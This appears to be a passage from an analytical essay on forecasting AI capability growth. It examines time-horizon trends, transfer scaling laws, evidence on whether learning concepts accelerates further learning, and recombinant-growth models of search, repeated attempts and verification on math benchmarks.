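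Forecasts change greatly if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the horizon first doubles in 131 days and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 1,310 days, or about three and a half years, so the horizon would become infinite on a particular date. That result depends on the 10 percent assumption, and nobody can estimate the percentage precisely from a few noisy doublings.

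It is also uncertain whether long tasks need few new skills. A project of several months may require someone to learn a new field, remember why a team made a decision in the spring, and notice that the original goal no longer makes sense. These problems hardly arise in a two-day task. Even if a language model already has the necessary skills, it must still become more reliable. In Ord's model, each doubling of the horizon requires halving the failure rate, and having the skills doesn't by itself make that easier. The argument is stronger if the missing skills are mainly those for finding and repairing errors, because a language model that learns them no longer fails at its first mistake.

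*METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument, but a single speedup from better post-training could also explain it.

### Size or post-training?

Larger models complete longer chains when other things are roughly equal. Sinha and colleagues found that within both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models kept their running totals correct for more turns, with no sign that the benefit was shrinking. They tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law. The larger models probably weren't just averaging out random slips, because majority voting over several answers from one model didn't reproduce the gain.

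Nevertheless, size and lower loss explain METR's trend poorly. If errors per step fall in proportion to excess loss, doubling the horizon requires halving that excess, which takes about 90 times the compute by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A doubling every 131 days would then require compute to grow more than 250,000-fold a year. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the formula, each doubling would still take about 50 times the compute. Errors on long tasks may not be proportional to excess loss, but they would have to fall far faster than it does for pretraining alone to produce the trend.

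OpenAI's models provide more direct evidence. METR's horizon rose about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed. Post-training and written reasoning are the most obvious causes, as they are for the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index over the same period. Better software for running the models on long tasks may also have raised the horizon.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that the fast growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. A developer that uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by increasing its total compute by about half. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute, unless the developer cuts back on pretraining or finds more efficient methods.

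## Does learning one concept make the next one cheaper to learn?

Learning one concept often makes a closely related one easier to learn, but there is little evidence that this benefit keeps growing as a model learns more. Unrelated kinds of data tend to interfere with each other, especially in small models. The loss curve could stay straight even if each concept made later ones easier to learn, so it can't settle the question.

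### What would count as acceleration

The acceleration claim is that the more concepts a model already knows, the fewer examples or parameters it needs to learn another. A fair test compares models of the same size that differ only in what they have already learned. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models need less data doesn't test the claim, because those models differed in size.

Even a fair test may show only a fixed reduction in the data needed, not one that grows as the model learns more. Suppose a model that knows Spanish needs half as much text to learn Portuguese as it would from scratch, and the same is true of every later language. The model then learns languages twice as fast, but its pace stays constant. For progress to accelerate, the tenth language would have to require less text than the fifth, and the twentieth less than the tenth.

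### How much new data can old data replace?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformers on Python code, either from scratch or after pretraining on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed without pretraining to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, this amount was roughly

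$$D_T = 19{,}000\; D_F^{\,0.18}\; N^{0.38}$$

where *D_F* is the number of characters of Python the pretrained model saw and N is its parameter count without embeddings. The table shows what the formula gives.

| Parameters | Python seen (characters) | Further Python that pretraining replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 300,000 | 59 million | 200 |
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 470 |
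| 400 million | 300,000 | 340 million | 1,100 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |

The formula is only a rough summary, since the measured ratio for the second row was about 1,000. But the benefit was clearly large, and it grew with model size. The ordinary text probably contained some Python, so the researchers checked whether this explained the result. Their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding another 0.3 percent should have doubled the effective amount. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit must have come from the ordinary text itself.

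The content of the pretraining data also mattered. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the formula gives 545 million characters instead of 142 million for the 40-million-parameter model in the second row.

When there was plenty of Python to train on, pretraining left the smallest models worse than models trained from scratch, even with far more Python than a model of that size could normally use. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They note that better training settings might have prevented it and that large models might behave differently.

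This experiment doesn't test whether the saving grows with knowledge, because the amount of pretraining text stayed the same. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) comes closer, since it varied the amount of pretraining for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Its formula for the loss after fine-tuning is

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the entropy floor. More pretraining shrinks the bracket, so the model needs less fine-tuning data to reach a given loss. But the bracket never falls below G, the "transfer gap". Suppose β is 0.3 and G is 0.9. Pretraining that reduces the bracket from 2 to 1 cuts the fine-tuning data needed to a tenth, but unlimited further pretraining would save only another 30 percent. On this account the saving grows with what the model has learned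 but soon approaches a limit. The limit is built into the formula, however, and the study accepts that a different formula might predict the data better.

### Which skills help which?

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) looked for prerequisites among skills. They count skill A as a prerequisite for skill B if a model trained on an equal mix of both learns B with no more data in total than a model trained on B alone. The test is demanding because only half of the mix is about B.

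One task in the study is a puzzle in which each variable after the first is defined by the one before it, as in "r is 1, y is not r, b is not y". Finding the third variable requires finding the first two. A model with 125 million parameters learned to find the third in 35.9 percent fewer training steps when it was trained equally on all three positions than when it was trained only on the third. Since only a third of its examples were about the third variable, it needed about a fifth as many examples of that kind.

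A skill can be a prerequisite in this sense without being logically necessary. Practising the tens digit in addition reduced the steps needed to learn the ones digit by 32 percent, even though one can work out the ones digit without knowing the tens digit.

The benefit also appeared in ordinary tasks. A model got better at writing questions in Spanish when three quarters of its examples were English questions or answers to questions in either language. But many kinds of data didn't help each other. A benefit appeared in 43 percent of the possible links between task categories in a large collection of instructions, but in only 4 percent of those between sources of legal text.

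The researchers used these links to choose training mixtures. Compared with random sampling, this lowered the average loss across 23 task categories by 3.2 percent for the 125-million-parameter model and by 5.1 percent for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, though question answering got worse at both sizes.

The chosen mixture made almost no difference to a model with 3 billion parameters that had already trained on a trillion tokens. After 3 billion more tokens, average benchmark accuracy was 64.4 percent with the chosen mixture and 64.3 percent with an equal mix of sources. The paper's claim that its mixture achieves more with 1 billion tokens than the equal mix does with 3 billion depends on the same 0.1-point difference. Perhaps the model had already learned most of the prerequisites.

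### When kinds of data compete

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and descriptions of molecules. They then trained models on pairs of these and compared each with two separate models of the same size, one for each kind. They fitted the formula

$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

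Here *C_ij* is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms measure competition. In a small model, competition outweighs the help, but competition shrinks as parameters and data grow. For speech and text, the formula predicted that the two effects would balance at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers tested this with a 30-billion-parameter model, which did better than the separate models.

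That is good evidence that competition can turn into help, though they tested only one pair at this size. It isn't evidence of compounding. *C_ij* is a constant, so once competition has disappeared, the formula allows no further gain from combining the two kinds of data.

Languages show a similar pattern. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much one language helps another, they trained a model on equal amounts of both and recorded how much text it needed to match a model trained only on the target language. The score is 0 if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as much text, half of it in the target language, so the other language neither helps nor hurts. A score of −0.2 means the bilingual model needed 10 percent more target-language text than the single-language model.

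In most pairs, the languages interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian did help each other. Most of the scores are estimates, because only 80 pairs were measured directly. In separate experiments, adding languages to the training text raised the loss on each one, but less in larger models.

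In their scaling law, each token of another language counts as a fixed fraction of a token in the target language. If all the languages grow in proportion, the effective amount of text is always the same multiple of the target text, so the other languages lower the loss curve without making it steeper. The law predicted the loss of new mixtures well, which suggests that a fixed benefit from the other languages describes these experiments adequately.

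Knowing the parts may not help a model learn to combine them. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on handwritten and spoken digits. One task was to give the last digit of the sum of a handwritten digit and a spoken one. Examples with only a picture or only a recording never improved performance on this task, and the networks stayed at chance until they had seen about 2,900 different pairs. Training on separate examples first and pairs later reduced the loss on the sums by 0.15, while mixing them throughout reduced it by 0.60. The networks were tiny, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if learning some concepts sped up learning others.

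### Are rare concepts any cheaper?

The title of Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, is a stronger claim against the idea that models can learn new concepts from little data. They studied 34 models that recognise or generate images, and counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in both an image and its caption in the training data. Performance rose by about the same amount each time a concept became ten times as common. For example, if 1,000 examples gave 40 percent accuracy and 10,000 gave 50 percent, reaching 60 percent would take about 100,000.

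The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions. They then collected 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Accuracy on these was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard image test.

This is strong evidence that image models learn rare concepts badly, but it is a weaker test of acceleration. It compares common and rare concepts in the same models, while a test of acceleration would compare how well models that know different amounts learn the same concept. We would need to know whether 1,000 pictures of eggnog teach a model more if it has already seen 100 million other pictures instead of 10 million. Among the models with higher capacity, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points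 on the rare concepts, which hints that prior knowledge might help. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a model's knowledge from the effect of its size.

### Would acceleration show in the loss curve?

Fitted scaling laws are evidence against very strong acceleration in learning. If learning some concepts greatly reduced the data needed for later ones, the loss might fall faster and faster as the data grows, and the line for the excess loss would bend downwards on logarithmic axes. The fitted laws show no lasting bend. Milder acceleration is harder to rule out, because the concepts left for later are also rarer, which could offset the gain.

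Michaud and colleagues' quantization model lets us calculate how the two effects combine. In that model, the *n*-th most common skill appears with a frequency proportional to n^−(1+α). Suppose that knowing the earlier skills reduces the number of examples needed for this one in proportion to n^−s. The amount of text needed to reach it is the number of examples divided by their frequency:

$$D \;\propto\; \frac{n^{-s}}{n^{-(1+\alpha)}} = n^{1+\alpha-s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{excess loss} \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha} \;\propto\; D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha-s)}$$

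The table uses α = 0.34, as in the earlier example.

| Examples needed per skill, each time the number of known skills doubles | Text needed for ten times as many skills | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same (s = 0) | 22 times as much | 0.25 |
| Fall by 29 percent (s = 0.5) | 6.9 times as much | 0.40 |
| Fall by half (s = 1) | 2.2 times as much | 1.00 |

Each row gives a straight line. If the number of examples needed to learn a skill halved with every doubling of known skills, the line would be steeper but still straight. It would bend downwards only if that number fell at least as fast as the skills became rare. The number couldn't fall that way indefinitely, because a model needs at least one example of a skill it can't work out from others.

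We can't tell from the measured exponents which row is closest to the truth. Hoffmann and colleagues' published data exponent of 0.28 corresponds to almost no acceleration, and Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.37 to a moderate amount. But the calculation depends on how quickly skills become rare, and Michaud and colleagues' measurement of this was far too imprecise to rely on. Later concepts may also be harder, in which case a model could need just as many examples for each one despite knowing more.

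Fitting could also hide a slight bend. Researchers don't know the entropy floor, so they choose the value that fits best. If the true line bends slightly downwards, a floor that is too low will straighten it.

### Can the curve be made steeper?

A steeper curve wouldn't prove acceleration either, because in the quantization model, careful data selection could produce one. If developers could choose text in which every target skill appeared equally often, the amount of text needed would grow only in proportion to the number of skills. The data exponent would then rise from 0.25 to 0.34, though no skill would have made another easier to learn.

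Changes to the network can also steepen the loss curve, though researchers usually expect a better architecture to lower it without changing its slope. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report that they steepened the curve by starting with a shallower transformer and adding layers during training. At 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much compute as any run used to fit the curve. Its loss was close to the prediction, and the compute advantage had grown to 1.8 times.

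They project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations, although that is about 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. If the floor is the same for both designs, an increase in the advantage from 1.55 to 2.7 times implies an exponent only about 5 percent larger. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an exponent that much larger would mean that halving the excess loss takes about 73 times the compute instead of about 90.

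Chen, Vegesna and colleagues suggest that adding layers during training works because networks learn simple patterns first and need depth mainly for the complex ones that come later. Starting with a shallow network saves compute early on, and the added layers let it do more steps of computation when those steps become useful. This would make the curve steeper even if learning the simple patterns didn't reduce the number of examples needed to learn the complex ones.

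## Does a larger space of combinations mean greater ability?

A larger space of combinations greatly increases ability only if extremely valuable combinations are not too rare and the model can find them without testing most of the others. There is little evidence on either point for language models. Economists have studied the same problem for decades, because many inventions combine older ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper and ink with a wine press.

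Most combinations are worthless. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recounts that when Paul Romer presented calculations of how many combinations there are, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. The value of a larger space therefore depends on how good the best combination is, and how much better it gets as the number of combinations grows.

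### The best of many

Suppose we have *m* ingredients and can include or leave out each one, which gives K = 2^m combinations. The value of each is an independent random draw from the same distribution, and we use only the best. Let S(z) be the probability that a combination is worth more than z. On average, K·S(z) of the K combinations are worth more than z, so the best value Z is typically near the point where that number is 1:

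$$K\,S(Z) \approx 1$$

Jones proves that for any continuous distribution, the distribution of K·S(Z) approaches a fixed distribution with an average of 1 as K grows. By the same reasoning, after K days of temperature measurements, the chance that the next day is the hottest so far is about 1/K in any unchanging climate.

The result depends on how quickly high values become rare. If they become exponentially rare, then

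$$S(z)=e^{-z} \;\Rightarrow\; Z \approx \ln K = 0.69\,m$$

If they follow a power law, then

$$S(z)=z^{-\beta} \;\Rightarrow\; Z \approx K^{1/\beta} = 2^{m/\beta}$$

The table uses β = 2 and adds two common distributions, the normal (the bell curve) and the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The units differ between columns, so only the growth within each column matters.

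| Ingredients | Combinations | Best value, normal | Best value, exponential | Best value, lognormal | Best value, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 million | 4.8 | 13.9 | 117 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7.0 | 27.7 | 1,150 | 1 million |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10.2 | 55.5 | 27,400 | 1.1 trillion |

(The exact averages are slightly higher, by 0.58 in the exponential column and by a factor of 1.77 in the power-law column.)

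In the exponential case, going from 40 to 80 ingredients multiplies the number of combinations by a trillion but only doubles the best value. The best value grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, as if each one added a fixed amount. In the power-law case, every two additional ingredients double the best value. If values have a maximum, as test scores do, the best value gets closer to that maximum.

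Language models fall short of even this, because they can reliably combine only a few skills at a time. Going from 10,000 concepts to 20,000 gives only 16 times as many sets of four. If values are exponentially distributed, that raises the best value by 8 percent, from 33.7 to 36.4. Under the power law, the best value becomes four times as high.

The choice of units also affects how fast ability appears to grow. If values follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, so the same set of combinations can show explosive growth in value but steady growth in the logarithm of value. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so it can't show which description is right. Money or hours of work saved would be a better scale, although a combination's monetary value depends on the market as well as the model.

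Jones also assumes that the values of combinations are independent, which is unlikely when two combinations share most of their ingredients. If their values are related, the search can be much easier. Suppose each ingredient either doubles or halves the value of any combination that includes it. With 40 ingredients, half of them good, the best combination is worth 2²⁰, or about a million, times the starting value. Testing each ingredient separately would find it in 40 tests, whereas testing every combination would take about a trillion. Separate tests may not work when ingredients affect each other's value, since knowing that chicken and ice cream are each good doesn't tell us how they taste together.

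### When testing costs something

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) argues that the ultimate limit on growth is our capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than the number of possible ideas. A review of this research, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, gives a worked example. An economy starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are useful, it gains 49 new ideas, which form new pairs with the old ones and each other. The next period adds 61 ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for several periods and then explodes, with 153 million new pairs to test in the sixth.

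If each test cost $1 million, the output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. From the sixth period on, most pairs would go untested, and the number of new ideas would depend on the research budget.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, put Weitzman's argument into equations. Let H be the number of new combinations, R the research budget, and π(x) the chance that a combination becomes useful if researchers spend x on it. Then

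$$\text{useful new ideas} = H\,\pi\!\left(\frac{R}{H}\right) \;\to\; R\,\pi'(0) \quad\text{as } H \to \infty$$

where π′(0) is the chance of success that the first small amount of spending buys. As an illustration, let π(x) = x/(1+x) and let the budget be 1,000. A thousand combinations then yield 500 useful ideas and a million yield 999, but no number of combinations can yield more than 1,000. Ten times the budget, spent on the same million combinations, yields about 9,900.

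The same limit applies to searching for the best combination. Someone who can run a billion tests can try every combination of 29 ingredients and nearly every combination of 30. A thirty-first ingredient adds another billion combinations but doesn't increase the number of tests they can run. From then on, if the tests are chosen at random, the best value found depends only on the number of tests. Running ten times as many tests adds 2.3 to the best value in the exponential case and multiplies it by 3.2 under the power law.

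Jones's model avoids this limit by assuming that researchers can evaluate every combination they can form. He defends this assumption by suggesting that only good ideas take long to evaluate. For example, anyone can reject chicken ice cream at once, and chess grandmasters often find the best move without considering most of the alternatives. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if every test required some resources, progress in Jones's model would slow.

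So a lot depends on how well one can guess which combinations are worth testing. A filter that discards 99.9 percent of combinations but never the best ones helps as much as being able to test a thousand times as many. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model AI as such a filter, predicting which combinations have the most potential. According to the review, they doubt that AI can keep up with the growing number of combinations forever, since 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

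A trained language model already contains such a filter, because it gives sensible continuations a much higher probability than nonsense. Learning more concepts could therefore raise its ability by improving its predictions, even if the number of possible combinations made no difference.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers can measure a simple form of this search by letting a model attempt each problem many times and counting the problems it solves at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

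$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If every problem had the same chance *p* of being solved on each attempt, the chance of failing every time would shrink exponentially, and a few more attempts would solve nearly all of them. With *p* = 0.5, only 0.2 percent would remain unsolved after nine attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, but the share left unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k*+1), which is 10 percent after nine attempts and 1 percent after 99. This share follows a power law because the remaining problems are increasingly the hard ones. If more problems have a *p* near zero, the share falls even more slowly, and problems with a *p* of exactly zero are never solved.

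The effect is visible with just two attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, now an older model, solved six of 48 very difficult math problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. If every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance of being solved, two runs should have solved about 11. The model's chances were concentrated on a few problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a similar result from 32 runs of GPT-5 on the wider FrontierMath collection. Another hundred tries would not have solved many more problems. Even pooling the runs of many models from that time would probably have left more than 30 percent unsolved.

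### Open problems with a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős, a newer benchmark, tests models on unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026) gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

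They then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying software.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Spending rose about elevenfold, from roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000 in total, while the number of problems solved rose from two to five. Solutions cost about $10,000 each in the benchmark run, and the three additional ones cost about $67,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom also changed the budget per attempt and spent part of the money on problems Astra had already solved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated attempts.

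Repeated attempts also aren't fully independent of each other. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs of problem 74 contained only three distinct arguments, and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

The 172 failures don't show how much additional attempts could achieve. If Astra had a 5 percent chance per attempt on each of the 56 problems, 172 failures in a row would be almost impossible. With a 1 percent chance, it would happen about 18 percent of the time. At that rate, a hundred attempts at each problem would solve about 35 of them, for roughly $1.7 million at $300 an attempt. If the chance is one in a million, the same number of attempts would almost certainly solve none.

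By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had already solved 17 of these 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). When companies announce their own results, we usually don't know how many attempts those results took. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company hasn't said how many. Without that number, we can't calculate a success rate or tell whether the results came from a capable model or a very large search.

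### Producing an answer and recognising it

A correct answer among a hundred attempts is useful only if someone can pick it out. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 20 percent of the time. Over 100 attempts, it will almost certainly produce the right answer at least once, but picking the most common answer will nearly always give the wrong one.

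An imperfect checker only partly solves the problem of finding the right answers among many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, only about 9 percent of the answers it accepts will be right. Making more attempts produces more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays the same.

Lean largely removes this problem for mathematics, because it almost never accepts a false proof. That makes large searches worthwhile even when success is rare. But writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. So Astra may have found correct arguments that it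 couldn't write in Lean within the budget.

Many other tasks have no comparable checker. A model can write a thousand business plans in an hour, but testing one may take years. In such tasks, a model's judgement about which ideas to try matters much more than how many it can produce.

### What the counting claim needs

More combinations would make ability grow faster than the number of concepts only if the combinations' values have a heavy tail, meaning that the share of combinations above a given value falls slowly as that value rises, roughly as in a power law. If that share falls exponentially, the value of the best combination grows at most in proportion to the number of concepts, even if testing took no effort and made no errors.

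Jones looks for evidence about the tail in patents. Under a power law, each new best idea beats the last by a sizable percentage on average, so a constant number of such ideas each year is enough for steady economic growth. With a thinner tail, the improvements are small, and steady growth requires more and more of them. The United States granted its own inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the power law. But by 2019 the number had risen to 186,000, and a count of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones concludes that the evidence favours thinner tails, but he is cautious because legal reforms changed what people patent and the breakthrough count hardly grew between 1950 and 1980.

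Inventions may also be a poor guide to what language models produce, and there seems to be no similar evidence for the models themselves. The Erdős results record only success or failure, so they don't show how much more valuable the best solutions are than ordinary ones. Researchers could score a large sample of a model's outputs, for example by the speed of the programs it writes, but a sample of a thousand contains almost no information about values that occur once in a trillion. In the table of best values, the lognormal and power-law columns differ by a factor of 1.5 at 1,024 combinations and by a factor of 40 million at 80 ingredients.
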